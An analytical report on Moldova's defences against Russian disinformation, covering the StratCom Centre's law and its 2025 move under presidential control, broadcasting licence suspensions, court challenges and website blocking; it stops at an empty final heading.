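# Moldova's institutional defences against disinformation: the StratCom Centre, broadcasting sanctions and EU support

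## Russian interference in Moldova and the bodies that respond to it

Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine and had about 2.6 million people in 2023, according to VSquare, a Central European network of investigative journalists. It became a candidate to join the European Union in 2022, opened accession talks in June 2024 and wrote the aim of joining into its constitution the same year. Its authorities and most outside researchers who have studied its recent elections believe that Russia has tried throughout this period to bring a friendlier government to power. Moldova has responded by creating new public bodies and giving some existing ones new powers.

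Moldova is exposed to Russian interference partly because of language. National minorities make up about 18 per cent of the population, and most of them follow the news in Russian or in their own language. People interviewed by ODIHR (2026), the office that observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, said that minorities meet more disinformation than other Moldovans because they rely on Russian-language social media, especially TikTok. Geography adds to the exposure. Transnistria, a breakaway strip on the left bank of the Nistru river, hosts around 1,500 Russian troops, many of them locals, according to SCEEUS's *Russia's Hybrid War Against Moldova*. In *Moldova's 2025 parliamentary elections*, Martinescu and Dima (2026) judge that Gagauzia, an autonomous southern region with a Turkic and Orthodox population, became the preferred staging ground for Russian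 influence after 2022.

Ilan Shor is a fugitive businessman who lives in Moscow. In April 2023 a court sentenced him in absentia to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, and two months later the Constitutional Court banned his party. His organisation carried on through successor parties, an online television channel, a foundation called Evrazia and direct payments to voters. Most of the operations described below are linked to it.

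### The votes at stake

Moldova is a parliamentary republic, so a change of majority could halt the EU accession process. That gives each of these votes its weight:

- **October–November 2024.** Voters approved EU integration in a referendum by a razor-thin margin and re-elected the pro-EU president, Maia Sandu, over the former prosecutor general Alexandr Stoianoglo.
- **28 September 2025.** Sandu's allies, the Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), won 55 of the 101 seats in parliament, down from 63 in 2021. Turnout was 52.21 per cent. In the last days before the vote the Central Electoral Commission and the courts excluded two parties over alleged illicit funding.
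- **November 2026.** Stoianoglo, standing as an independent, became governor of Gagauzia with 58.71 per cent of the vote. He beat the candidate of the pro-Russian Party of Socialists, as Meduza's *Moldova's former prosecutor general elected governor of Gagauzia* (2026) records.
- **2027–2029.** Local, presidential and parliamentary elections are due. Alexandru Musteața, the director of Moldova's Intelligence and Security Service (SIS), said in November 2026 that Russia was already preparing for them and that his officers could see the activity in Gagauzia. He gave no details, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Mołdawia* (2026).

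ODIHR called the 2025 election competitive, but "marred by serious cases of foreign interference".

### How the interference works

Television is the oldest route. After the state suspended the licences of 12 broadcasters in 2022 and 2023, some of them moved online, where the rules were looser. Shor set up an internet channel, Moldova24, to replace the stations he had lost, and a free streaming service, HaiTV, carried it alongside several Russian channels. Kevin Limonier and Maxime Audinet did fieldwork in southern Moldova in the summer of 2025. In IRSEM's *The Last Mile of Russian Interference*, they describe clandestine equipment, linked to cybercriminal networks, that lets households watch Russian television. They also caution that access to Russian media does not fully explain its influence. In Gagauzia, they argue, Russian narratives succeed partly because people feel politically and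 socially marginalised, whether or not they are.

The best-documented operation of the 2025 campaign is a network of people paid to post. Journalists from the BBC and the Moldovan weekly Ziarul de Gardă joined it undercover, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab then collected what its members had published. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes how the network operated. Russian-speaking "curators" ran its groups on Telegram, a messaging app. They trained recruits with recorded tutorials during the day and a group call at 8 p.m., set each a daily quota of posts or comments, and used automated Telegram accounts to collect the links that determined pay. Reliable recruits rose to the rank of "InfoLeader". They had to put the messages into their own words but copy the hashtags exactly, and the curators admitted deliberately misspelling some hashtags to track their spread. The network offered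 the BBC's reporter 3,000 lei a month, almost €200, through the Russian state bank Promsvyazbank, according to Adnkronos' *Moldova, BBC discovers network offering money in exchange for posts* (2025).

DFRLab counted 253 inauthentic accounts, most of them on TikTok, with 28,708 posts and some 55 million views, or about twenty views for every inhabitant of Moldova. About 44 per cent of the posts appeared between July and September 2025, and more than a quarter mentioned PAS. The view count measures the network's activity better than its influence, because it does not separate voters from viewers abroad or from the network's own members, who had instructions to like and share one another's posts. The ease with which the network switched parties is perhaps more revealing. It began by promoting Shor's Victory Bloc, but when the electoral commission refused to register several of his parties, the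 curators told at least some members to erase all trace of the bloc from their profiles and promote another party, Moldova Mare.

Proxy news sites are used to hide where a claim came from. Martinescu and Dima traced one example, the allegation that PAS was redrawing the electoral map to keep Transnistrians from voting. Rybar, a Russian military channel on Telegram with 1.3 million followers, posted it first. Rybar's offshoots in other languages and the websites of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news aggregators, copied it. The Islander, an outlet run by two Irishmen with a history of work in Russian state media, adapted it for English speakers, and a cluster of TikTok accounts posted identical videos of it. The researchers found more than 260 posts with the same core message, 55 of them on a single day and 15 within one hour. The timing strongly suggests coordination. The grievance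 did have some basis, since ODIHR confirms that the electoral commission opened fewer polling stations for Transnistrian voters than at earlier elections.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) followed a parallel operation it calls Operation Undercut, which attacked Sandu, PAS and European integration. The company detected the operation on TikTok for the first time. WatchDog.MD's *Externally Facing Influence Campaigns* (2026) presents four case studies of Kremlin-linked efforts to sway policymakers, think tanks and journalists in the United States and Europe rather than Moldovan voters.

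Most of these operations use artificial intelligence to save labour. The BBC's reporter and her fellow recruits were taught to draft posts with ChatGPT and warned that AI could make them look unnatural. ODIHR's monitors found unlabelled AI-generated videos, including a deepfake that promised a 50 per cent cut in the price of gas. In EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*, the Romanian outlet Context.ro reports finding 128 TikTok accounts that behaved like AI-driven bots and left more than 50,000 comments in two months. It could not establish whether they belonged to Matryoshka, a known Russian operation. President Sandu said in July 2025 that AI generated most of the false content in circulation (Sandu (2025), in *Statements by President Maia Sandu*), but neither ODIHR nor DFRLab put a figure on that share.

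The evidence for 2026 is thinner, and much of it comes from the state. In January the StratCom Centre, a government body created in 2023 to counter disinformation, concluded that Russia had moved from crude propaganda to subtler methods that borrow the authority of Western sources, according to Moldpres' *CCSCD report*. WatchDog.MD's cases partly support this. In September the Centre's director, Liliana Vițu, said that interference had grown in a year without national elections, and pointed to bots, AI-generated content and networks of minor influencers (Colun (2026), in *Liliana Vițu, despre noile tactici ale Rusiei*). She may well be right, but the Centre is not a neutral judge of the threat's size because it exists to counter it.

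### Vote buying and the official figures

Social media posts leave traces that outsiders can count. Payments to voters mostly do not, so nearly every number on vote buying comes from officials, and the numbers measure different things:

- Moldovan authorities estimate that $39 million reached the accounts of thousands of citizens before the 2024 votes, according to New Geopolitics' *Interfering from Exile*.
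- The authorities had identified schemes involving more than 138,000 accounts and transactions since the 2024 votes, according to information from the head of the Moldovan police that ODIHR cites.
- Sandu said in July 2025 that Russia planned to spend about €100 million through cryptocurrencies alone, and that the authorities had already imposed some 25,000 fines for selling votes.
- Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's lost battle in Moldova* puts the cost of the whole 2025 campaign at around $150 million, on the basis of open sources, and attributes its design to Russia's presidential administration.

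These figures can't meaningfully be added together or read as a trend, because one is an estimate of transfers, another is a forecast, and another is a total for everything from propaganda to protests. According to UNN's *Russian fake news network wants to influence elections in Moldova*, police chief Viorel Cernăuțeanu described a shift in Shor's efforts from mainly money in 2024 to mainly disinformation in 2025.

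The evidence that the schemes existed is stronger than the evidence of how much they cost. ODIHR considered the vote buying credibly established, relying on investigative journalists as well as the authorities. Organisers gathered voters' personal data in dozens of Telegram groups and paid through cryptocurrency and cards tied to Promsvyazbank accounts. Between mid-July and mid-October 2025, investigators carried out 848 searches, detained 122 people and opened 20 criminal cases. In August 2025, a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, then governor of Gagauzia, to seven years in prison for using Russian funds in her 2023 campaign.

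Links to Russia are much harder to establish for parties that win votes openly. Democracy at Home, a populist party with no realistic chance according to the polls, won six seats in parliament after flooding TikTok. Of the 2,171 posts that Martinescu and Dima collected from its online followers, at least 337 were duplicates or near-duplicates. The party declared campaign spending of €10,474, less than 0.4 per cent of the total reported by all contestants, and the electoral commission withdrew its public funding over illegal and undeclared financing. This is good evidence of hidden money and artificial reach, but it does not by itself show that the party took orders from Moscow.

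The Alternativa Bloc, in which Stoianoglo was a leading candidate, is a more contested case. Martinescu and Dima call it a pro-Russian conduit behind a pro-European façade. ODIHR's monitors counted 163 pro-EU posts from the bloc and six pro-Russian ones, which is as consistent with a façade as with sincere support for the EU. Stoianoglo was among the politicians who complained that the fight against disinformation had become a weapon against the opposition.

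### What the terms mean

Three terms recur in this field, and they cover different ground.

The broadest term is *hybrid threat*, which means a hostile campaign that combines several means short of open war. On election day in 2025, for example, a cyberattack led the authorities to block a hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline. Bomb threats interrupted voting in Moldova and were reported at polling stations in five other countries. False reports also spread that bridges over the Nistru had closed for construction.

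*Foreign information manipulation and interference*, or FIMI, is the EU's term for intentional, coordinated efforts by foreign actors to manipulate a country's public debate. FIMI is defined by conduct, so the content need not be false. In December 2024 the paid network's curators had members post dance videos under a shared New Year hashtag and promised an iPhone to those with the most views. The exercise involved no false claims, but it trained the network to act in unison.

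Moldova's parliament changed the definition of *disinformation* in the country's audiovisual code on 31 July 2023. According to *Audiovisual Code amended again* (Richter, 2023), the old definition covered the intentional spreading of false information "created with the aim of inflicting harm" on state security, as well as on individuals, social groups or organisations. The new one covers the intentional public spreading of information "whose false or misleading nature can be verified" and that is "likely to harm national security".

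The amendment narrowed the definition by excluding malicious falsehoods about private people or companies unless they also threaten the country. It also widened the definition, because the regulator no longer has to show that anyone meant to do harm. During the 2025 campaign, for example, one story claimed that routine call-up papers for national service were connected to the war in Ukraine. Under the old wording, a case against a station that broadcast the story would have depended on the purpose behind it. Such a case now depends on whether the claim is verifiably false or misleading and whether it would probably damage national security, and the second question leaves much to the regulator's judgement.

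The code governs broadcasters, but ODIHR found in 2025 that Moldovan agencies had no agreed definition of disinformation and that neither the law nor official guidelines set criteria for recognising FIMI.

### Who can do what

The bodies that respond to Russian interference act under separate laws. The audiovisual code gives the Audiovisual Council, the broadcasting regulator, the power to punish disinformation. The longer licence suspensions and the website blocks came from other bodies. According to ODIHR, the suspensions during the state of emergency were based on security and disinformation grounds, the Investment Council later extended them on grounds of security and unclear ownership, and the intelligence service ordered the website blocks on national security grounds.

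| Body | Legal basis | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| StratCom Centre (Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation) | Law 242/2023 | Advises state bodies; cannot fine, suspend or block |
| Audiovisual Council | Audiovisual Media Services Code (174/2018), with the changes in Law 248/2023 | Warns and fines broadcasters; can suspend a licence for up to seven days for repeated disinformation |
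| Commission for Exceptional Situations, chaired by the prime minister | State-of-emergency powers, 2022–2023 | Suspended licences during the emergency |
| Investment Council (Council for the Promotion of Investment Projects of National Importance) | Authorisation from parliament shortly before the emergency ended | Can suspend licences without prior court review |
| Intelligence service (SIS) | Law on the Intelligence and Security Service | Can order websites blocked, since 2024 also outside an emergency |
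| EU Partnership Mission (EUPM Moldova) | Mandate from the Council of the EU; launched May 2023 | Advises; has no executive powers |

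## The Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation

Of the Moldovan bodies that deal with disinformation, the StratCom Centre is the only one parliament set up specifically for that purpose, and it has the weakest legal powers. Its staff, about 14 people at the end of 2025, monitor the information space, advise ministries on what to say and train officials. Most of the argument about the Centre has been over who controls it. It answered mainly to parliament until August 2025 and has answered to the president since then.

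### From "Patriot" to Law 242

In May 2023, President Sandu announced plans for a National Centre for Informational Defence and Combating Propaganda, known as "Patriot", and put a draft law on her website for ten days of public consultation. She argued that freedom of expression "cannot be a screen for lies". According to Richter (2023), *Draft statute on the National Centre for Informational Defence and Combating Propaganda*, the president would have coordinated the centre's activities, started work on its communications programme and, with parliament's approval, appointed its first director. The board would have had 11 members, including three from civil society chosen by the centre.

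A rival draft, *Lege cu privire la constituirea Instituţiei Publice „Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică* (2023), appeared on WatchDog.MD's website in June. It proposed a public institution for strategic communication "and transparency" and also tied it to the president's duties in defence and national security.

Parliament adopted Law 242 on 31 July 2023, and it took effect on 18 August. The final text, *Lege privind Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Combatere a Dezinformării* (Parlamentul Republicii Moldova, 2023), dropped the martial name and made the Centre an autonomous authority. "Patriot" was meant to coordinate and implement state policy on information security, whereas the Centre's task was to help existing institutions work together. The president lost the coordinating role but still proposed the director and appointed the deputy. Civil society kept two of its three seats,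 and a parliamentary committee, rather than the Centre, chose who filled them.

### What the Centre may do

Article 6 gives the Centre a wider mission than its name suggests. The mission covers disinformation and also coordinated efforts to spread messages of any origin that could endanger national interests, which the article says include joining the EU. Read literally, that could include a farmers' union's truthful campaign against accession. Article 5 requires the Centre to be politically neutral, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to promote one side of the country's main political dispute. In *Our Mission*, its account of its own work, the Centre describes "filling the information space with messages that support Moldova's European and democratic path".

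The Centre's practice may be narrower than the wording. In Pro TV's *Republica Moldova, fără pârghii directe pentru eliminarea conținutului de pe marile platforme* (2026), its current director, Liliana Vițu, says her staff look mainly for coordinated behaviour and the infrastructure behind it. They step in when, for example, a message goes viral within an hour, because that suggests someone has paid for a network and prepared it in advance.

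Under Article 8, the Centre can monitor and analyse the information space and recommend that public authorities, media outlets and technology companies act to remove the causes of disinformation and foreign interference that threaten national security. It also develops "national narratives" and communication guides for other institutions. Article 9 entitles it to request and receive information, including personal data and state secrets, within the limits of the law and its remit. If its staff find a breach of the law, they can report it to the competent authority or the police.

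The Centre cannot fine anyone, suspend a licence or block a website. An editor who ignores its recommendations faces no penalty under Law 242, and Vițu says that removing a post is "absolutely" the platforms' decision. Its leverage comes from referring cases to bodies that can impose penalties. Two of these, the Audiovisual Council and the intelligence service, had seats on the Centre's governing council under the 2023 law, so a broadcaster might well have taken a recommendation more seriously than its legal status required.

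That council had 11 members under Article 14. Nine came from the state: the director and one person each from the president's office, parliament, the State Chancellery, three ministries, the Audiovisual Council and the intelligence service. The council approved the Centre's plans and evaluated its results by majority vote, so the two civil society members could not block a decision by themselves.

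Even the appointments to those two seats were disputed. Twelve people applied, and the committee chose Valeriu Pașa of WatchDog.MD and Petru Macovei, according to Albasat's *Valeriu Pașa and Petru Macovei to be proposed to board*. Moldova 1 reported that a deputy named Vartanian accused both in parliament of spreading unconfirmed information themselves. Macovei admitted deleting a post about a letter, while Pașa stood by his statements about Russian hackers attacking government websites.

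### The move to presidential control

In May 2025, a group of PAS deputies introduced a bill to reform the Centre. Parliament passed it on 10 July and it took effect on 12 August, less than seven weeks before the parliamentary election. The law's changes to the controls on the Centre matter much more than its change to the Centre's name. It replaced "Combating" in the name with "Countering" to put more emphasis on prevention and public education, according to Radio Moldova's *Disinformation Center moved to Presidential authority*.

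| Control | Law of 2023 | Reform of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Autonomous authority | Under the president's authority |
| Choice of director | Parliament, on the president's proposal after an open competition, for five years | The president |
| Dismissal of director | Parliament, by a majority of all elected deputies and on listed grounds | The president |
| Council | 11 members who approve plans and evaluate results | Unpaid members who only advise |
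| Evaluation of results | The council | The president, in the bill as introduced |
| Parliamentary oversight | A committee checks legality, respect for human rights, political neutrality and effectiveness | The bill as introduced deleted this article, but the Centre still reports to parliament |

The director also gained a seat on the Supreme Security Council, the president's advisory body on defence and security.

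Guvernul Republicii Moldova's *Aviz la proiectul de lege pentru modificarea unor acte normative* (2025), the government's formal opinion on the bill, summarises the sponsors' argument that placing the Centre directly under the president would let the state respond faster to security threats and apply one communication policy without delays. The argument has some merit, because the 2023 law required parliament to approve the Centre's structure and staffing, which Sandu could settle by decree a month after the reform. But speed does not explain why the bill removed parliamentary oversight. The committee examined the Centre's work in an annual report, after the event, and could hardly have delayed its response to a disinformation campaign.

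The opposition accused the bill's sponsors of "wasting public money", "lacking transparency" and seeking "political control" over state institutions, according to Radio Moldova's *Presidential control*. The complaint about money is the weakest of these, given how little the Centre costs. The complaint about control is more serious, although the reform's immediate effect was smaller than it appears. PAS already had a majority in parliament, so oversight passed from the president's allies to the president. The change would matter much more if rival parties held the presidency and parliament.

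Some of the bill's supporters saw the issue too. At a public hearing on 30 June, Cristina Snegur of Amnesty International Moldova said the draft set no term for the director and asked for a limit of four years. Lilian Carp, who chaired the committee, agreed and wanted the term to match the president's. He said a new president "might have a different vision" for the Centre. That president might also be hostile to the EU, and could replace the director without asking parliament. This seems to me a problem for the reform's supporters at least as much as for its opponents. A fixed term would help only if the law also limited a president's grounds for dismissing the director.

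The government supported the bill in principle but found many faults in the drafting. The bill still described the Centre as "autonomous" in one paragraph and subordinate to the president in another. The sponsors had not explained why they were abolishing the post of deputy director, or who would run the Centre when the director was away. The government also objected to giving foreign development partners seats on the advisory council, because their representatives might gain access to state secrets. The law as passed nevertheless allows "strategic partners" to sit on the council.

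### Vague functions and new definitions

Andrei Richter, who teaches at Comenius University in Bratislava, criticised the law soon after parliament adopted it. His main complaints in *Statute on StratCom enforced* (Richter, 2023) are that the Centre's functions are "quite vague" and do not focus on analysis and advice for the authorities, and that the law's definitions differ from those in European law. He also objects that the law identifies neither the aims of foreign interference nor its source, "the aggressor state".

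This last objection is only partly fair. The law's definition of foreign interference covered foreign governments, their agencies and non-state actors that manipulate opinion in another country for their own strategic, political or ideological aims. It did not name Russia, but Parliament did in a separate policy document for the Centre, which it approved in December 2023.

The 2025 reform partly addressed the complaint about definitions. The bill described foreign information manipulation as an intentional and coordinated pattern of manipulative behaviour that threatens or could harm "values, procedures and political processes". This is close to the EU's definition, which also focuses on conduct, and it suits cases such as the paid TikTok network.

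But the government thought it unclear whether the new definition covered campaigns aimed at the economy or social cohesion, since it mentioned only political processes. The wording the government quoted also leaves out the foreign actors and the likely harm to national security that the 2023 definition required. The bill added the terms "sensitive security information", which the government warned officials could confuse with state secrets, and "societal resilience", which it called ambiguous.

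Richter's complaint about vague functions remains more relevant, because the main changes the government listed concern definitions and control, not the long list of tasks in Article 8. The Centre has since moved further from the analytical and advisory role Richter had in mind. StratCom's *Informational Threats Facing the Republic of Moldova* (2026) says the Centre has developed from a mainly analytical body into "a hub of operational knowledge" that offers decision-makers options for strategic communication.

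### Staff and money

The Centre has struggled to hire. Parliament gave it 24 posts, of which it had filled 13 by April 2025. In September Sandu raised the ceiling to 29 and approved two main departments, one to monitor and analyse the information space and the other to build resilience in institutions and society, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan President gives green light to Center for Strategic Communication*. The Centre's plan for 2026, *Planul de activitate al Centrului pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare a Dezinformării* (2025), lists only 48 per cent of posts as filled, or about 14 people. The same table gives staff turnover as 30 per cent and, implausibly, staff satisfaction and motivation as 100 per cent.

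The state budget for 2025 allotted the Centre 12.25 million lei, or about €600,000, roughly two thirds of it for staff. By the end of the year the budget had fallen to 8.47 million lei, of which the Centre spent 88.4 per cent, according to Rudenco's *Strategic Communication Center sent nearly 1,000 reports to META and Google*. The empty posts probably explain much of the cut. Donors, mainly the EU Partnership Mission, provided equipment and software worth 2.07 million lei. The authorities' estimate of the money sent to voters before the 2024 elections is more than fifty times the Centre's original budget.

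### What the Centre has produced

Parlamentul Republicii Moldova's *Hotărâre privind aprobarea Concepției de comunicare strategică și contracarare a dezinformării* (2023), a policy document from December of that year, sets the direction of the Centre's work. It names five themes for state communication: European integration, social cohesion, economic resilience, stronger defence and regional security. It originally ran to 2028, but parliament later extended it to 2030. It describes the Centre's mission as essential to "aligning public discourse with national interests". This wording lends support to critics who suspect the Centre of wanting to manage opinion, although the document also commits the Centre to stay strictly within Law 242.

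The Centre publishes annual reports on information threats, and separate reports on hybrid threats and the state's response to them. StratCom's *Amenințări cu care se confruntă Republica Moldova* (2025), on the votes of October 2024, concluded that public debate needed more "positive messages" to explain policies to citizens. StratCom's *Manipulare informațională și reziliență democratică* (2026), published in January, covers cases that the Centre's staff documented between 1 October and 22 December 2025. According to the English edition, StratCom (2026), the report omits details of the Centre's analytical tools, sources and institutional partners. There are good security reasons for these omissions, but outside researchers can't repeat the analysis as they could with DFRLab's.

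In the second half of 2025 the Centre also sent Meta and Google 113 requests concerning 976 posts, accounts and advertisements, and the companies blocked 77 per cent of these items. This suggests that the Centre mostly flags material that breaks the platforms' rules, but the figure does not measure how many people had already seen the material.

By its own count, the Centre carried out 96 per cent of its plan for 2025. However, the plan for 2026 reveals how much basic work remained:

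- **Early warning.** Parliament's policy document had called for a rapid alert system between state institutions. Two years later, the target was still only to settle the concept for an early-warning mechanism.
- **Shared data.** The Centre had tested a common platform for recording information manipulation, but only internally. It hoped to connect three institutions in 2026, and listed their reluctance to share data among the risks. The right to request information under Article 9 evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation.
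- **Training.** The Centre planned 12 sessions for civil servants in 2026 and a new course for judges and prosecutors, with a target of 20 people from the justice system.
- **Guidance.** It planned 14 thematic and five sectoral communication guides for public institutions, as well as four published analyses of influence operations.

These are targets rather than results. The Centre lists as a risk that it lacks tools to measure how its work affects resilience. It compiles a yearly National Information Resilience Index, and one of its performance indicators is public trust in state institutions, which it wants to raise from 46 to 60 per cent. Neither measure can isolate the Centre's contribution. Trust in the state, for example, depends far more on prices, courts and pensions than on anything the Centre's 14 people could do.

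### From Revenco to Vițu

Ana Revenco, the first director, had been Sandu's adviser on defence and security and then interior minister. Parliament appointed her on 19 October 2023, as Moldpres' *Ana Revenco* (2023) reported that day. Pro TV's *Ana Revenco pleacă de la conducerea Centrului pentru Comunicare Strategică* (2026) dates the appointment to March 2023, which can't be right because parliament did not create the Centre until July 2023.

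Revenco's appointment was provisional and for 12 months, according to Moldpres' *Decision on appointment of Ana Revenco as head of Strategic Communication* (2023). The law allowed this so that the Centre could start work without waiting for an open competition. According to Munteanu's *Ana Revenco pleacă din funcția de directoare a Centrului pentru Comunicare Strategică* (2026), Sandu later set up a commission to run the competition, but when the year ended the Centre announced that Revenco would stay until a successor took over. She stayed until August 2026, nearly three years after her appointment.

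Revenco announced her departure on 4 August 2026. She said she had accepted a seemingly impossible mission, with no model to copy, and was leaving a working institution whose approach officials in Brussels were studying. The next day Sandu accepted her resignation and appointed Liliana Vițu by decree. Neither of the Centre's two directors was chosen through the open competition that the 2023 law prescribed.

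Vițu had led the Audiovisual Council for almost five years (Președinția Republicii Moldova, *Șefa statului a numit-o pe Liliana Vițu-Eșanu în funcția de directoare*). She announced her resignation a day before her new appointment, according to Pro TV's *Liliana Vițu preia conducerea Centrului pentru Comunicare Strategică* (2026). She promised clear explanations, partnerships and early warnings of manipulation campaigns, in a statement quoted in Onisim's *Liliana Vițu, numită în funcția de directoare a Centrului pentru Comunicare Strategică* (2026). Ursachi's *Directoarea StratCom* (2026) reports that by November she was predicting a "much broader attack" on everything connected with European integration.

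The two bodies remain separate after Vițu's move. The Audiovisual Council still decides on penalties for broadcasters under its own law, and she gave up her vote there when she resigned. But the separation depends on people as well as laws. Within a day, she went from heading a regulator that is supposed to be independent to a post filled by the president, and she can now refer broadcasters to her former colleagues. This does not prove that politics influenced her decisions as a regulator, but it makes it harder to persuade a broadcaster who lost a case before her that the state's advisers and its regulators work independently of each other.

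## Suspended television licences, blocked websites and freedom of expression

Two bodies other than the Audiovisual Council, the broadcasting regulator, made the largest decisions against broadcasters. A commission chaired by the prime minister suspended 12 television channels in 2022 and 2023. A government council that vets investments then kept ten of them off the air and acted against 21 other stations. The regulator mainly supplied monitoring findings, which the commission cited as grounds for the suspensions.

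### Three legal routes

The audiovisual code requires the Audiovisual Council to proceed in stages. The council monitors programmes and can warn or fine a broadcaster when it finds a breach. If a broadcaster it has already penalised repeatedly airs disinformation, the council can suspend its licence for up to seven days or remove it from the national multiplex, the shared digital signal that carries channels across the country. Parliament wrote this rule in July 2023, partly in reply to the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. According to Richter, the commission had found in October 2022 that the code's wording on the "gradual application" of sanctions was "too vague" and left room for misuse.

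The regulator can also end a station's broadcasts by refusing to extend its licence. According to Moldpres' *Audiovisual Council does not extend broadcasting licence for two TV stations*, it refused Familia an extension after ten fines totalling more than 150,000 lei (about €7,500) for offences such as a lack of local programmes. It also refused one to Primul în Moldova, which was already off the air.

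The Commission for Exceptional Situations drew its powers from the state of emergency. Parliament declared one in January 2022 over an energy crisis, reintroduced it on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and kept extending it until 31 December 2023. The Commission's orders bound everyone in the country, and it could suspend a licence without going to court first. A suspension could last only as long as the emergency, which for the first channels meant more than a year.

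A law on investments important to state security allowed the Investment Council to act against broadcasters without a court decision. The council could ask a broadcaster for information about its owners and money, and suspend its licence while examining the answers. If the council then refused to approve the investment, it could withdraw the licence, order the owners to sell their shares within 60 days, or both.

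Media Azi's *21 TV and radio stations targeted by the current mechanism* describes how the council got this power. On 8 December 2023 Prime Minister Dorin Recean announced that the suspended channels would not return in the new year. Ten days later, two deputies added the new power to an electricity market bill after its first reading. Parliament adopted the bill on 22 December without public consultation on the addition. The council first used the power on 27 December, and the public learned of it two days later. Cristina Durnea, a lawyer who studied the mechanism for the Independent Journalism Center, calls it a substitute for the emergency powers, and the dates strongly support her view.

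### The main decisions

| Date | Body | Stations | Stated grounds | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Commission for Exceptional Situations | Primul în Moldova, RTR Moldova, Accent TV, NTV Moldova, TV6, Orhei TV | Inaccurate coverage of Moldova and the war; control by people under international sanctions | State of emergency |
| 30 October 2023 | Commission for Exceptional Situations, on the intelligence service's proposal | Orizont TV, ITV, Prime TV, Publika TV, Canal 2, Canal 3 | Breaches of the law; threat to information security before local elections | State of emergency |
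| 27 December 2023 | Investment Council | Ten of these 12 | Investments in areas important to state security | Until the owners supplied information |
| 20 March 2024 | Investment Council | Canal 5, Maestro FM | Suspicion that the owners were involved in activities against state security | Temporary |
| May–November 2024 | Investment Council | The same ten channels | For five of them, undisclosed bank accounts and links to Shor and the oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc | Licence withdrawn, or owners told to sell |
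| March 2025 | Investment Council | TVC21 | Incomplete documents about shareholders | Temporary |

Some accounts say the council kept six channels off the air in December 2023, and others say ten. Media Azi's *Channels with Suspended Licenses Will Not Return to the TV Screen* (2023) explains that the ten channels belonged to six companies. The remaining two channels, RTR Moldova and NTV Moldova, had asked the regulator to withdraw their licences.

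The case for the first suspensions was the strongest. *Six Moldovan TV channels suspended* (Richter, 2023) reports that all six channels retransmitted programmes from Moscow. Euronews reported that four regularly carried material from Russian channels that the EU banned on the same day for "disinformation and war propaganda". People associated with Shor owned some of the suspended channels. TV6 called the decision "totally unfounded". The Russian foreign ministry said that it deprived "millions" of Russian speakers of their last news in their preferred language, though that figure seems high for so small a country.

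The evidence for the second round of suspensions, which the government announced six days before local elections, is much thinner. According to IPN's *Commission for Exceptional Situations suspends licenses of six TV channels*, the intelligence service's director, Alexandru Musteața, said the channels' editorial policy aimed at "launching a national disinformation campaign", and that the Audiovisual Council had also found multiple violations. The Independent Journalism Center (2026) found that the regulator had penalised only one of the six channels, Orizont TV, for inaccurate information, and none under the code's provision on disinformation. So the staged sanctions that parliament had tightened three months earlier had not begun for these channels when the Commission suspended them.

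The Investment Council's decisions varied in quality. At the meeting where it suspended Canal 5 and Maestro FM, it found no risk in the ownership of several other broadcasters, including R Live TV and Radio Plai, according to Moldpres' *Decision by Moldova's Council for promotion of investment projects of national importance* (2024). The reasons given for withdrawing three companies' licences that May were more specific than anything in the emergency orders: the companies had disclosed only one bank account while holding others, and some of their transactions confirmed links to the "Plahotniuc-Shor group" (Government of Moldova, 2024). Outsiders can't check these claims without the bank records.

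The suspension of TVC21's licence is the hardest to defend. The government called the problem "an administrative matter related to the company's shareholders" and said it was unrelated to the station's editorial work. In the Independent Journalism Center's *Statement on the Suspension of TVC21's Broadcasting License* (2025), seven organisations called the penalty "manifestly disproportionate".

By March 2025 the council had taken decisions affecting 31 television and radio stations, including the ten it inherited from the Commission. It did not close all 31. For example, it approved Datina FM's ownership in September 2024. The European Commission counted 19 licences suspended or withdrawn.

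### What the courts did

No broadcaster had won its case against the emergency orders by November 2025, when Media Azi's *The status of the cases of the 12 TV stations suspended* (2025) reviewed all the cases. The four companies affected in December 2022 sued the next day. Two courts each refused to hear the case, and the Supreme Court decided only on 29 March 2023 which of them had to. Judges twice declined to lift the suspensions in the meantime. The Chișinău Court rejected the complaint on 28 December 2023, three days before the emergency suspensions were due to expire.

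RTR Moldova then missed a deadline and lost its case for good in June 2025. The other three companies were still waiting for the Court of Appeal, which had postponed two hearings and failed to hold a third.

The second group had no more success. The Court of Appeal rejected ITV's claim in January 2025 and Orizont TV's in October, while the case of Prime TV and Publika TV was approaching final arguments. The Supreme Court had sent this group to a different court from the first, although the cases were nearly identical, which Durnea calls a "gross inconsistency". Telestar Media, the insolvent owner of Canal 2 and Canal 3, appears to have sued too, although Media Azi reports that it never did. A Supreme Court file shows that the company sued the Commission and in November 2023 appealed against a refusal to suspend the order.

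The owner of Prime and Publika caused some of the delay by asking for two postponements. But a suspended television station loses its staff, advertisers and viewers within months, so even a victory in 2026 would probably come too late to restore it.

### Blocked websites

The intelligence service blocked dozens of websites during the emergency, according to internetfreedom.blog's *NGOs in Moldova condemn new mechanism for imposing media restrictions* (2024). Musteața ordered 31 of the blocks on the same day as the second round of suspensions, and the service published the list.

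Blocking continued after the emergency and became harder to track. The Independent Journalism Center cites ODIHR's count of more than 85 websites blocked on national security grounds in the first nine months of 2025, including 35 during the election campaign and 22 on the day of campaign silence before the vote. The intelligence service's decisions were not public, and no complete register showed which addresses it had blocked, for what content or for how long. A site blocked on the eve of an election has no realistic chance of a court hearing before the polls open.

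The European Court of Human Rights treats the blocking of a whole website as an extreme measure, comparable to banning a newspaper or a television channel. Authorities should normally start by blocking the exact page, and extend the block to the whole site and then to the shared server only if nothing narrower works. On election day in 2025, the Moldovan authorities blocked a whole hosting platform, which is among the broadest of these measures. The block was still that broad even though it is more understandable as a response to a cyberattack than it would have been as a response to something the sites had published.

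### Where the channels went

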